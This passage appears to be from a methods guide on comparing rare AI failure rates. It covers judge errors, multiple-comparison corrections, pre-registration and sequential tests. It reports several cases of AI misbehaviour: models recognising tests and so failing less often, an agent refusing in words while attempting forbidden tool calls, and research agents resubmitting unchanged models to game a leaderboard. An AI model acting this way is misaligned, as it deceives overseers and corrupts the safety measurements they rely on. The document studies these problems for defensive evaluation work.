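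Missed failures distort the comparison less than false alarms do, provided the judge misses the same share in both arms. If the true failure rates are 0.2% and 0.1%, a judge that catches 90% of failures and never raises a false alarm reports 0.18% and 0.09%, which is still a halving. When failures are rare, almost every trial is a chance for a false alarm. If the same judge had a specificity of 99%, about 85% of its flags would be wrong at a true rate of 0.2%.

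A drop in false alarms can also look like a drop in failures. Suppose the new version has the same true failure rate as the old one, but extra training makes it write more cautiously, so the judge wrongly flags 0.5% of its harmless answers instead of 1%. The table gives the expected number of flags per 10,000 trials.

| | Real failures flagged | False alarms | Total flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, true rate 0.2% | 18 | 100 | 118 |
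| New version, true rate halved | 9 | 100 | 109 |
| New version, only the style changed | 18 | 50 | 68 |

The change of style produces an apparent reduction of 42%, from 118 flags to 68, which is far larger than a real halving produces. The fall is also highly statistically significant, and running more trials would make the company more confident in a benefit that doesn't exist.

### Judges that favour one system

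Real judges make errors of this size, and their errors differ from system to system. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) had eight automated judges score the same 1,040 responses that small versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 gave to a jailbreak. One of the researchers labelled every response by hand and found 4.2% of the Llama 2 responses and 5.0% of the Llama 3 responses harmful. The judges' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%.

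Two of the judges ranked the models in opposite orders. The HarmBench classifier flagged 4.4% of Llama 2's responses as harmful and 1.9% of Llama 3's, mainly because it missed 16 of Llama 3's 26 harmful responses. Most of those answered requests for misinformation, such as fake news. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 3.5% of Llama 2's responses and 7.7% of Llama 3's. It flagged 34 Llama 3 responses that the human hadn't counted as harmful, and 32 of those were apparently refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. The tool scores only the response, so it can flag a refusal that mentions a bomb.

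The human labels came from one person, and Wan and colleagues treat them as a reference point, not as the truth. Some of the disagreement is about what counts as harm. A judge that counts any answer other than a refusal will include an obviously absurd fake news story, which a judge that looks for plausible harm will exclude. This choice can determine a study's findings. Gringras calculated that replacing the language-model judge with a keyword search for refusals would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

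A fixed rule for detecting failures can have the same problem as a language model. Cartagena and Teixeira used a program to detect forbidden tool calls and checked it on legitimate requests, where it should have found none. It flagged 1.8% of runs under the neutral prompt and 7.7% under the prompt that encouraged tool use, so changing only the prompt roughly quadrupled the false alarm rate. The rate also varied by model, from 0 of 648 runs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 14.2% for DeepSeek V3.2.

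Their results also show that a judge that read only the agent's final message would miss many attempts at forbidden tool calls. Under the tool-encouraging prompt, GPT-5.2 refused the harmful request in words 266 times but attempted a forbidden tool call in 211 of those runs. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, only about 7% of refusals came with a forbidden call. An intervention that teaches an agent to refuse in words could therefore lower such a judge's failure count without preventing any forbidden calls.

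### Checking the judge

When failures are rare, people can read every flag. With 10,000 trials of each version, the judge in the example above raises about 227 flags in total. After reviewers discard the false alarms, about 18 real failures remain for one version and 9 for the other. A review of this kind exposed the false alarms in AISI's sabotage tests.

The reviewers shouldn't know which version produced a transcript, because someone who expects the new version to be safer may excuse its borderline cases. Even with the version's name removed, a request for approval in the transcript would identify the new database agent, so the company could show reviewers only the changes to the database, with both versions' results mixed in random order.

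Reviewing flagged trials doesn't recover the failures that the judge missed. If the new version's style lowers the judge's sensitivity from 90% to 45%, the failure count halves even if the true failure rate is unchanged and the review is perfect. Testers therefore also need to audit unflagged trials from both arms, but a random sample finds very few missed failures. With a true failure rate of 0.2% and 90% sensitivity, the judge misses about one failure in every 5,000 trials, so an audit of 500 unflagged transcripts will find none 90% of the time. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the rate of missed failures would then be 0.6%, three times the true failure rate.

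Using several judges makes the audit more efficient. In Wan and colleagues' data, all eight judges rated 918 of the 1,040 responses harmless. At least one judge flagged each of the other 122, which included at least 45 of the 48 responses that the human had counted as harmful. A reviewer could have found almost all of the harmful responses by reading 12% of the total, but would still miss any failure that every judge overlooked.

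The company can also measure sensitivity directly by planting known failures among the transcripts. If it plants 60 failures and the judge catches them all, the judge's sensitivity to failures of that kind is probably at least 95%. The planted transcripts should imitate the style of each version, because the comparison depends on whether the judge is equally sensitive to both.

A correction formula is the remaining option. Solving the equation for the observed rate gives

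p = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For an observed rate of 1.18%, the formula gives (0.0118 − 0.01) / 0.89, which is the correct 0.2%. But the answer depends heavily on the false alarm rate the company assumes. If it assumes 0.8% instead of 1%, the formula gives 0.42%, and if it assumes 1.2%, the formula gives a negative failure rate.

Any interval for a corrected rate must account for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. Measuring a false alarm rate of 1% to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 38,000 harmless transcripts that people have checked. Correction works well for common failures, but when failures are rare, reviewing the flagged transcripts usually takes less work and is more reliable.

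### When two failure rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together make it meaningful to compare attack success rates, the shares of attacks that succeed against a system. The first is *conceptual coherence*, which means the true rates behind the two figures must be worth comparing. Testers have to specify what counts as a failure, which requests they are sampling from and what resources the attacker has. They also have to combine repeated attempts in the same way for both figures. Comparing a rate based on one response with a rate based on the worst of 392 fails this condition, even if the judge makes no errors.

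The second condition is *measurement validity*, which requires the observed rates to measure those true rates accurately. This can fail when the prompts don't request anything harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities from a large jailbreak study and found only one that would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if answered. A high "attack success rate" on such prompts may reflect helpful answers to acceptable questions.

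A judge's errors can also make the measurements invalid. Chouldechova and colleagues construct an example in which two systems each fail half the time and a judge classifies 80% of each system's outputs correctly. The judge's errors are mostly misses for the first system and mostly false alarms for the second, so the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%. A single accuracy figure is therefore not enough, and they recommend measuring the judge's performance separately for each system and each attack method. They cite a study in which judges frequently mistook a safe behaviour peculiar to Claude 2.1 for a harmful one.

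Even when two arms meet every requirement about prompts and judges, the model may recognise that it is in a test more often in one arm than in the other. Suppose both versions of an agent fail in 0.6% of runs when they take the situation to be real and never fail when they suspect a test. If the old version suspects a test in 10% of runs and the new one in 60%, their true failure rates in the test are 0.54% and 0.24%. The intervention then appears to prevent more than half of the failures, although it prevents none in real use if neither version suspects a test there.

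Safety training could have this effect if the training examples resemble the test tasks. Giving both versions the same tasks doesn't help, because one version may recognise a task as a test while the other takes it to be real. Running more trials doesn't help either. Kaur points out that if a model follows a single policy whenever it infers that it is in a test, the whole test can reveal only that policy.

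Testers can measure how often each version mentions that it might be being tested, as the AISI researchers did. If one version does so much more often, the failure counts may not be comparable. Similar rates are only weak evidence that the counts are comparable, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Comparing only the runs without a mention doesn't solve the problem, since the model may have recognised the test in those runs too, and it may leave each arm with a different selection of tasks. It's better to build the test from real customer tasks, with the same tools and data formats, so that both versions have few clues that they're being tested.

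## What goes wrong when many interventions or outcomes are compared?

Developers often try many fixes and keep the one with the best record. Suppose the company tries 20 equally good interventions on its database agent, from new system prompts to extra training. The agent deletes data in 0.3% of its runs under every one, and each intervention gets 1,000 trials.

Suppose a company tests 20 interventions in 1,000 trials each, and every intervention has a 0.3% chance of a deletion per trial. Each intervention then has a 0.997^1000, or 5%, chance of recording no deletions. The chance that all 20 record at least one deletion is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so there is a 64% chance that at least one intervention records none. If the company reports only that one, that intervention will look better than the others when it isn't. Another 1,000 trials of the same intervention would produce three deletions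 on average.

Selecting the best result also makes its confidence limit unreliable. For 1,000 trials without a failure, the exact version of the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 0.299%, just below the true rate of 0.3%. A 95% limit should be too low at most 5% of the time, but a company that publishes only the best of its 20 records will publish a limit that is too low 64% of the time. Dividing the accepted error rate by the number of interventions corrects this. The limit becomes −ln(0.05/20)/1,000, or 0.6%, which is valid for whichever of the 20 interventions does best.

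Comparing the best record with the worst is even more misleading. About half the time, the 20 counts will include both a zero and a count of six or more. The company could then announce a "significant" result of 6 to 0 between two equally safe interventions.

### One experiment, many comparisons

A company that tests a single intervention can have the same problem. It might score the transcripts with five judge prompts, use four definitions of a harmful deletion, repeat the test on three models and split the tasks into two groups. That gives 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 120 comparisons. If they were independent and each had a 5% false positive rate, the chance of at least one false positive would be 99.8%. Scoring the same transcripts in several ways gives correlated results, so the real chance is lower but still well above 5%.

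Comparing interventions within subgroups makes it easy to find a winner by accident. An overall result of 8 to 6 is almost no evidence of a difference, but it may consist of 6 to 0 on tasks involving customer records and 2 to 6 on everything else. Someone who divides the tasks in enough ways will probably find a split like this, and can usually think of a reason for it afterwards.

Fisher's test gives some protection against false positives because it is conservative when failures are rare. If each of the 20 interventions had its own baseline arm, also with a true rate of 0.3%, the test would give a false positive in about 1.2% of comparisons. The chance of at least one false positive among the 20 comparisons would be 22%, counting errors in both directions. That is much lower than 64%, but still more than four times the 5% that readers expect.

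### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg

Statisticians control two error rates. The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of at least one false positive among a set of tests. The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. A company that announces ten successful interventions might accept that one in twenty such announcements is wrong, in which case controlling the false discovery rate is enough. A company that will deploy one intervention because of its test result has more reason to control the family-wise error rate.

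The next table shows invented results for five interventions, each tested against its own baseline arm of 1,000 trials. The p-values come from the coin-toss formula, and each correction sets a limit that the p-value must not exceed.

| Intervention | Failures, baseline to treated | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 to 0 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
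| B | 8 to 0 | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| C | 7 to 0 | 0.016 | 0.010 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| D | 6 to 0 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| E | 4 to 2 | 0.69 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Bonferroni's method divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so with five tests the threshold for each is 0.01. This keeps the chance of at least one false positive to at most 0.05, because that chance can't exceed the sum of the five separate chances. Interventions A and B pass the 0.01 threshold.

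Holm's method works like this:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, then 0.05/3, and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value that exceeds its limit. Everything before it is significant.

A, B and C pass, and the procedure stops at D. The limits can rise because each test that passes has either detected a real difference, which leaves fewer tests that could give a false positive, or given a false positive, which the 5% already allows for. Holm's method gives the same family-wise guarantee as Bonferroni's and never finds fewer significant results, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni's except that it is easier to explain.

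Benjamini and Hochberg's method controls the false discovery rate. It multiplies 0.05 by each p-value's rank and divides by the number of tests, which for five tests gives limits of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.05. The analyst finds the largest p-value within its limit and accepts it along with every smaller one. A to D all pass. If no intervention works, any discovery is false, and the method keeps the chance of announcing one at 5% or below. Its guarantee requires independent or positively correlated tests, while Bonferroni's and Holm's hold for any correlation.

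Many papers report adjusted p-values, which readers can compare directly with 0.05. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) used Holm's method on 27 comparisons between an automated scoring model and language-model judges. It multiplied the smallest p-value by 27, the next by 26 and so on, raised any result lower than the previous one to match it, and capped the results at 1. Four differences remained significant, two in each direction. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), a study of whether language models have consistent preferences, used the Benjamini–Hochberg method. It multiplied each p-value by the number of tests and divided by its rank, with the smallest p-value ranked 1, then took the smallest result at that rank or any later one. Intervention D has an adjusted p-value of 0.062 under Holm and 0.039 under Benjamini–Hochberg.

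### Which tests belong together

All three methods depend on how many tests the analyst counts. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing language models, ranks nine models by their published scores on a 14,042-question test. The library corrects for all 36 pairs of models, not just the eight pairs of neighbours that readers mostly look at, because a ranking implies a comparison of every pair. After correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbours were not significant. The library's documentation warns that ignoring comparisons made but not reported is a common error.

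K models form K(K − 1)/2 pairs (*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, 2026), so the company's 20 interventions give 20 comparisons with the baseline but 190 with one another. Showing that one intervention is the best is therefore much harder than showing that it beats the baseline. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* compares eleven ways of handling multiple tests, partly by how often they find the truly best option significantly different from every other. When failures are rare, they will seldom find this, because the runner-up usually has only one or two more failures than the winner.

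Splitting tests into separate families makes each correction less strict. With 18 comparisons in one family, the Bonferroni correction requires a result of at least 10 to 0. With three families of six, it requires only 8 to 0, but the chance of at least one false positive among the 18 can then be as high as 15%. An analyst who chooses the families after seeing the p-values can pick the grouping that gives the result they want, which is why *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) declares its families beforehand.

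Some studies correct for multiple comparisons within each family of tests and make no formal claim across families. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), which looks for bias in how language models respond to different users, corrected its tests of individual words within each comparison but not across nine subject areas or across its several models and measures. It therefore treats patterns across subject areas as descriptive. It recommends that later studies use hierarchical false discovery control, which first tests whole groups of hypotheses and then tests individual hypotheses within the groups that pass.

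### What correction costs when failures are rare

To survive Bonferroni's correction for m comparisons, the coin-toss p-value for a result of k to 0, 2 × (1/2)^k, must be no larger than 0.05/m, which means that

2^k ≥ 40 × m.

With one comparison, 6 failures under one intervention and none under the other are enough for significance, with a p-value of 0.031. With 18 comparisons, the limit for each falls from 0.05 to 0.05/18, or 0.0028, which is far below 0.031. If all k failures occur under one intervention, 2^k now has to be at least 40 × 18, or 720. Nine failures to none gives only 2^9 = 512, so the company needs 10 to 0.

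Each doubling of the number of comparisons adds only one failure to the requirement. A hundred comparisons require 12 failures to 0, and a thousand require 16 to 0. Even these small increases matter because the company sees so few failures. A test that expects eight baseline failures has an 81% chance of detecting a perfect intervention if it is the only comparison, but a 28% chance if it is one of 18. Raising that chance back to 80% requires about 12.5 expected baseline failures. At a baseline rate of 0.3%, that takes about 4,200 trials per arm instead of 2,700.

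Partial reductions require more data to detect. *Resolution Diagnostics* calculates that correcting for 40 comparisons raises the critical value in the sample-size formula from 1.96 to 3.23, which multiplies the required sample by 2.11. Detecting a halving of the failure rate would then take about 148 failures instead of 70. Holm's method would require no more than that, and possibly fewer.

### Leaving out tests that could never succeed

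Bonferroni's method is stricter than necessary here because it counts tests that could not have produced a false positive, such as any with five failures or fewer in total. In 1990, the statistician Robert Tarone proposed leaving these tests out of the count.

*Familywise Error Rate Controlling Procedures for Discrete Data* (Zhu and Guo, 2017), a paper motivated by safety data from drug trials, describes Tarone's procedure. For each comparison, the analyst finds the smallest p-value possible given its total number of failures. Then, starting from k = 1, the analyst counts the comparisons whose smallest possible p-value is at most 0.05/k. The analyst stops at the first k that is at least as large as this count and uses 0.05/k as the significance threshold for every test.

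Suppose 15 of the company's 18 comparisons have five failures or fewer in total, and the other three have seven, eight and nine.

1. With k = 1 the limit is 0.05. Three comparisons could reach it, and three is more than one.
2. With k = 2 the limit is 0.025. The same three could reach it, which is still too many.
3. With k = 3 the limit is 0.0167. Three comparisons could reach it, so the procedure stops.

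A 7 to 0 result has a p-value of 0.0156, so it passes. The company now needs a 7 to 0 result instead of 10 to 0, without running another trial. Dropping comparisons based on their total number of failures is legitimate because the total doesn't reveal which arm the failures fell in. It would not be legitimate to drop comparisons because the new version looked unpromising.

*Statistically Significant Pattern Mining with Ordinal Utility* (2020) applies the same refinement to data-mining searches with so many hypotheses that Bonferroni's method becomes too conservative. One flaw of the refinement is that a result can miss significance at the 5% level but reach it at a stricter one. For example, one comparison might have six failures in total and another a 19 to 7 split, with a p-value of 0.029. At the 5% level, both comparisons could reach significance, so the limit is 0.025 and the 19 to 7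 split is not significant. At the 3% level, the comparison with six failures can't reach significance and drops out, so the limit is 0.03 and the same split is significant.

Zhu and Guo's own method avoids this flaw and never finds fewer differences than Tarone's. To adjust a p-value, it calculates each comparison's chance of producing one at least that small if the intervention made no difference, then adds up these chances. For the 7 to 0 result, the comparison with seven failures contributes 0.0156, the one with eight contributes 0.0078 and the one with nine contributes 0.0039. The other 15 contribute nothing. The adjusted p-value is 0.027, compared with 0.047 under Tarone's method and 0.28 under Bonferroni's.

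### Pulling extreme results towards the group

Corrections for multiple tests change which results count as significant, but not the estimated failure rates. An intervention with no failures in 1,000 trials still has an estimated failure rate of zero. A *hierarchical model* pulls each estimate towards the group average. It treats the interventions' true rates as draws from a shared distribution and uses all the results to estimate how much those rates vary.

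A simple version needs only the mean and variance of the counts. If all 20 interventions have the same true rate, chance alone makes the variance of their failure counts about equal to the mean. Any excess suggests real differences. Each estimate is then a weighted average of the intervention's own rate and the group's, with a weight on its own rate of

w = (variance − mean) / variance.

Suppose the 20 counts average 3 and have a variance of 6, so w is one half. An intervention with no failures gets an estimated rate of 0.15%, halfway between zero and the average of 0.3%, and one with six failures gets 0.45% instead of 0.6%. If the variance is only 3, as expected on average when all 20 interventions are equally good, w is zero and every intervention gets 0.3%, so none looks better than the others.

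A variance estimated from 20 small counts is unreliable. Equally good interventions with a mean of 3 can easily produce a variance from 1 to 5, and a variance of 5 would give a weight of 0.4 to differences that are due only to chance. The model also assumes that there is no prior reason to expect one intervention to differ from the rest. If 19 of the interventions are changes of wording and one physically removes the agent's permission to delete, pulling that one's estimate towards the others makes little sense.

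### Eighteen planned comparisons

Cartagena and Teixeira's study of forbidden tool calls shows how correction works when failures are common. They planned 18 comparisons, one for each pair of three system prompts (neutral, safety-reinforcing and tool-encouraging) on each of six models, and used a Bonferroni-corrected significance threshold of 0.0028. All 18 differences were significant before correction and 16 afterwards. The two that lost significance were between the neutral and tool-encouraging prompts, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (p = 0.007) and Kimi K2.5 (p = 0.017).

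Holm's method would have kept all 18 results. After 16 have passed, it compares the next p-value with 0.05/2, or 0.025, and the last with 0.05. Both p-values are well below these limits. The two results were therefore lost because of the correction method that was used, although correlation between repeated runs makes all the p-values somewhat too small.

Cartagena and Teixeira reported later analyses, such as which subject areas were hardest, without correction and labelled them exploratory. This division is reasonable. Their strict limit did little harm because the models attempted forbidden calls in 5% to 85% of runs, depending on the model and prompt. With only a few failures per arm, the same limit would probably have ruled out every finding.

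### When machines propose the fixes

AI agents can generate many more than twenty candidates. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 that propose training methods to reduce problems such as deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks. Five agents worked in parallel on each of ten problems. For each method, an agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes, received a score on several safety benchmarks and posted the result to a shared leaderboard. The agents tried between 44 and 221 methods per problem.

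The top score on such a leaderboard is partly luck, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it is biased upwards because it is the best of roughly 150. If 150 methods all had a true score of 50% on a benchmark of 200 questions, with independent errors, the best would score about 59% on average. The reported gains were often much larger than those 9 points. On deception, for example, the best method closed 82% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, and luck could hardly account for most of that.

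The winners were chosen and checked in stages:

1. The agents optimised their methods on three to five benchmarks per problem.
2. The researchers took the leading methods and chose the one that scored best on a held-out benchmark, which the agents had never seen.
3. They tested the chosen method with Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model stages a difficult conversation and a judge scores the worst behaviour in it. They also tried the method on larger models.

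The held-out score of a chosen method is slightly inflated because the researchers used it to make the choice. They did not use the Petri results to choose methods, so those results are a fair test. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model on almost every problem and conversation length. The method that topped the leaderboard before the researchers made any choice using the held-out benchmark also beat the untrained model on that benchmark for all ten problems.

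A fresh test can show that an intervention works without showing that it is the best one. Chen and colleagues audited four methods from across the leaderboard for each of two problems. On deception, where lower Petri scores are safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method 5.4 and the top-ranked method 5.7. On prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads, the untrained model scored 8.7, the mid-ranked method 2.5 and the top-ranked method 2.1. Most of the benefit had come by the middle of the leaderboard, but with only four methods per problem, the researchers could not tell whether the gains had really levelled off.

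A method can also score best because it suits one test. When the agents optimised against a single prompt-injection benchmark, their best method closed 71% of the gap there. Of two other benchmarks for the same problem, it closed 2% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 12% on the other. These results showed that the gain was narrow. Fresh questions from the original benchmark would not have shown this, because the improvement on that benchmark may well have been real.

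Some agents resubmitted the same model in the hope of a better score. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 proposed methods as cheating, and 26 of those were resubmissions of this kind. One agent called resubmitting "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One lucky resubmission reached the top three of its leaderboard, but none became a reported winner. For the database agent, submitting an unchanged version 20 times would give the same 64% chance of a perfect record as trying 20 different interventions.

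Chen and colleagues used only benchmarks on which the untrained model had clear room to improve, and they list rare failures as an open problem. A leaderboard would be of little use for rare failures. If 150 methods all had a true failure rate of 0.3% and each got 200 trials, about 82 would have no failures and tie for first place.

The final check should also differ from the scores that the agents optimised. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation concentrates an agent's mistakes where reviewers are least likely to catch them, and that agents with the same weights and training data may make correlated errors. In Chen and colleagues' main experiments, Claude models proposed the methods and another Claude model ran and judged the Petri audits, so a blind spot shared by these models could go undetected at all three stages.

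### Does strict correction hide real dangers?

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that a stringent correction for multiple comparisons, such as Bonferroni's, could hide a real risk. They study *harmful capability uplift*, the increase in a person's ability to cause harm when an AI model helps. In such studies, they consider overlooking a model that pushes a malicious person past a catastrophic threshold worse than raising a false alarm, so they favor lenient corrections. They recommend reporting both raw and corrected p-values, with effect sizes and confidence intervals, and planning for at least 95% power instead of the usual 80%.

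Correcting for multiple comparisons can hide a real harm. Suppose one of 18 interventions introduces a kind of failure that never occurs in the baseline arm, at a rate that gives eight failures on average. Bonferroni's correction raises the chance of missing it from 19% to 72%. In PresenceBench, someone who saw only the corrected p-value for the excess of unsafe answers might well have ignored it, but Arroyo Gallego and colleagues flagged the excess for follow-up.

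The company should separate the search for harm from the claim that one intervention is better. In a search, a false alarm leads only to a few thousand more trials or an afternoon of reading transcripts, so the company can use raw p-values or a lenient false discovery rate. It should also read every catastrophic failure in the treated arm, even if there is only one and the control arm has none, a difference too small for any test to find significant. When the company claims that an intervention is safer, a false positive means that customers rely on a protection that doesn't work, so a strict correction is the cautious choice. Vaccaro and colleagues' argument doesn't count against a strict correction here, because it is about overlooking harm.

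Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive corrections for testing a model for many dangerous capabilities at once. If a laboratory publishes ten separate claims that a capability is absent, each based on 1,000 clean trials, it needs an upper limit of 0.53% on each rate, instead of 0.3%, to keep the chance of any false claim at 5%. But if it releases a model only if the model passes all ten tests, it can use the uncorrected limits. A model with one rate above its limit has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, so its chance of passing all ten is also at most 5%.

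If the company wants to show that one intervention is better, it should usually run new trials rather than apply a strict correction for multiple comparisons. It can use its 20 sets of 1,000 trials to choose a candidate by any rule it likes, then compare that candidate with the baseline on new tasks. This is a single comparison, so a 6 to 0 split in failures is again enough for significance. If the candidate is no better than the baseline, the chance of a significant result in its favour in the new trials is at most 2.5%, however many other candidates it beat. If the company tests three finalists instead of one, the required split rises only to 7 to 0.

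The company has to leave the winner's original trials out of the final count. Suppose an intervention with a true failure rate of 0.3% wins with no failures in 1,000 trials, then has three in a fresh 1,000. The fresh trials alone give 0.3%, but pooling both sets gives 0.15%, half the true rate. The fresh test also has to be large enough, which at this baseline rate means about 2,700 trials per arm even for a perfect intervention. A company that can't run that many trials can still deploy its best candidate as a reasonable bet, but it has no grounds to advertise the perfect record as evidence that the candidate is safer. Fresh trials protect against selection among candidates only if the company also fixes the outcome and the stopping point before it starts, because switching outcomes or repeatedly checking the counts brings the same problem back.

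## What should be fixed in advance, and what does pre-registration prevent?

When a comparison rests on six or seven failures, a decision about one run can turn an inconclusive result into a significant one. Testers make many such decisions, usually in good faith, and often after they have seen which version is ahead. *Pre-registration* is a time-stamped record of the hypotheses, outcome measures and planned analysis, made before anyone sees the data. The testers can publish the record or leave it in escrow with an outside body. Either way, readers can check whether the testers changed the rules after seeing the counts.

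### How one run can change the result

Suppose the old database agent deletes data in six runs and the new one in one, which gives a p-value of 0.125. The team looks into the new version's failure, finds a backup and decides that the deletion wasn't permanent, which changes the count to 6 to 0 and the p-value to 0.031. The decision may be correct, but the team probably didn't search as hard for backups in the old version's six failures.

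A team that is free to drop one failure is much more likely to get a false positive. If two equally safe versions have seven failures between them, the chance that all seven belong to the old version is 1 in 128. A 6 to 1 split in the same direction is seven times as likely. If the team can always find a reason to exclude the new version's only failure, the 6 to 1 split also becomes significant, and the chance of a false positive rises from 1 in 128 to 1 in 16.

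Excluding runs as faulty can change a result in the same way, even when failures are common. In the scaffold study by Gringras, Gemini 3 Pro gave unreadable answers to 1.0% of multiple-choice questions on its own and to 3.4% inside ReAct, a scaffold that lets the model reason and use tools in a loop. ReAct lowered the model's safety score by 1.6 percentage points when unreadable answers were counted as wrong, but raised it by 0.6 points when they were excluded.

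Researchers have more of these choices in AI experiments than in most others. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, ran 2,430 variants of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of a number seen earlier to pull later estimates towards it. The variants differed in the model, the system prompt, the questions and the treatment of outliers, among other things. Some showed strong anchoring and others showed a strong effect in the opposite direction, so a researcher who reported only a few variants could have supported almost any conclusion.

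### Stopping at a convenient moment

A team can give any agent a perfect record by stopping just before its first failure. In practice, it might publish the results up to the last clean run and dismiss the next one as a fault in the setup. If the true failure rate is p, the average number of clean trials before the first failure is

(1 − p)/p.

An agent with a true failure rate of 0.3% completes an average of 0.997/0.003, or about 332, clean trials before its first failure. An agent that fails ten times as often averages about 32. If the reported results stop just before the first failure, both agents have a perfect record.

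The rule of three still gives a valid limit despite this trick. After 332 clean trials, the upper limit is 0.9%, well above the true rate of 0.3%. To bring the limit below the true rate, the agent would have to complete about 1,000 trials before its first failure. That happens only 5% of the time, which is the error rate a 95% limit allows. The length of the record is therefore still informative, even though the absence of failures isn't. But if the team starts again after each failure and publishes only its longest clean streak, the limit becomes unreliable too. After ten streaks, or about 3,300 runs, there is a 40% chance that at least one is long enough to put the limit below the true rate.

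Repeated testing also makes false positives more likely in comparisons. Suppose two versions are equally safe, and the team applies Fisher's test after every failure, planning to stop as soon as the result is significant. By the time the versions have had 20 failures between them, the chance of a false positive is 10.7%. With a single test after the twentieth failure, it would be 4.1%. If the team keeps going indefinitely, it is certain to get a significant result.

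### What the plan should contain

The table shows what a plan for the database agent could fix in advance, assuming the old version's failure rate is about 0.3%.

| Choice | Example |
|---|---|
| Event and adjudication | Any loss of records that the task didn't call for, whether or not a backup exists. Two reviewers who don't know the version decide unclear cases. |
| Trial unit | One run on one new task |
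| Primary outcome | The share of trials with at least one event |
| Smallest reduction that matters | Half of the old version's rate |
| Number of trials | 18,000 for each version |
| Stopping rule | One check halfway, stopping if p is at most 0.01. The limit at the end is 0.04. |
| Exclusions | Only runs that crash before the agent receives the task. The team repeats the task with both versions. |
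| Analysis | Fisher's exact test, with an exact interval for the risk ratio |
| Result that counts against the intervention | An interval for the risk ratio that lies entirely above one half |

With 18,000 trials per version, the company has about an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the failure rate. If the approval rule does halve it, the company should expect about 54 failures from the old version and 27 from the new one. If the rule has no effect, both versions should have about 54, and the interval for the risk ratio would run from roughly 0.7 to 1.5. That would rule out a halving, so the study could provide evidence against the intervention as well as for it. A test with 1,000 trials per version couldn't rule out a halving, because three failures in each version would be compatible with a large benefit or a large harm.

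The event definition needs the most work, because people can disagree about what counts as an event when the definition uses terms such as "catastrophic". The company can write down how it would classify a few dozen borderline cases from earlier tests and give the list to the reviewers. It can still measure other outcomes, such as unauthorised edits, as long as it labels them secondary and doesn't make one the main result because it looks better.

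Vaccaro proposes a template that adds items relevant to AI systems: the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the sampling settings, the limit on retries, and the prompt and version of any model used as a judge. Researchers using the template also report how many prompts and models they tried during development. Trying 15 prompts before choosing one is legitimate, but readers should know, because the researchers may have chosen the prompt that gave the result they expected.

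### Checking the counts as they come in

A company can look at the results while data are still coming in if it uses a sequential test, which sets in advance the rules for stopping early and accounts for the repeated checks.

The oldest of these methods is the *sequential probability ratio test*, or SPRT, which the statistician Abraham Wald devised in the 1940s. Suppose the company would accept an agent with a true failure rate of 0.03% but not one with a rate of 0.3%. After every trial, it updates the likelihood ratio for the lower rate over the higher one:

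1. A clean trial multiplies the ratio by 0.9997/0.997, or about 1.0027.
2. A failure multiplies it by 0.0003/0.003, or 0.1.
3. If the ratio reaches 20, the company accepts the agent and stops.
4. If the ratio falls to one fifth, the company rejects the agent and stops.
5. Otherwise, it runs another trial.

An agent with no failures passes after 1,108 trials. A failure in the first 257 trials leads to immediate rejection, while a later one adds about 850 trials to the number needed to pass. The error guarantee holds because, if the true failure rate is 0.3%, the expected value of the likelihood ratio stays at 1 however long the test lasts, so the probability that the ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

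An agent with a true rate of 0.03% passes this test 89% of the time, and the test takes about 1,200 trials on average. A fixed-length test with similar power would need 1,580 trials and allow one failure, so the sequential test saves almost a quarter. An agent with a rate of 0.3% is usually rejected after about 500 trials on average. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that their version of the SPRT needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when a dangerous capability is absent. That figure is a best case and an average, and an individual test can take longer than the fixed one. The method also can't make a short clean record more convincing. Even if the alternative is a rate of exactly zero, the ratio reaches 20 only after 998 clean trials, the same number that the rule of three requires for a limit of 0.3%.

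Some versions of the SPRT can reject a hypothesis but never accept it. *Learning to be safe, in finite time* (2020) uses one to find unsafe "machines" among several options that a learning system can try. The test stops when the likelihood ratio is high enough to declare a machine unsafe, and otherwise it continues with another observation. According to *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021), such a test eventually detects every unsafe machine, and its chance of wrongly declaring a safe one unsafe stays below a chosen limit. Such a test suits monitoring after release, when a company wants an alarm and has no natural point to stop watching.

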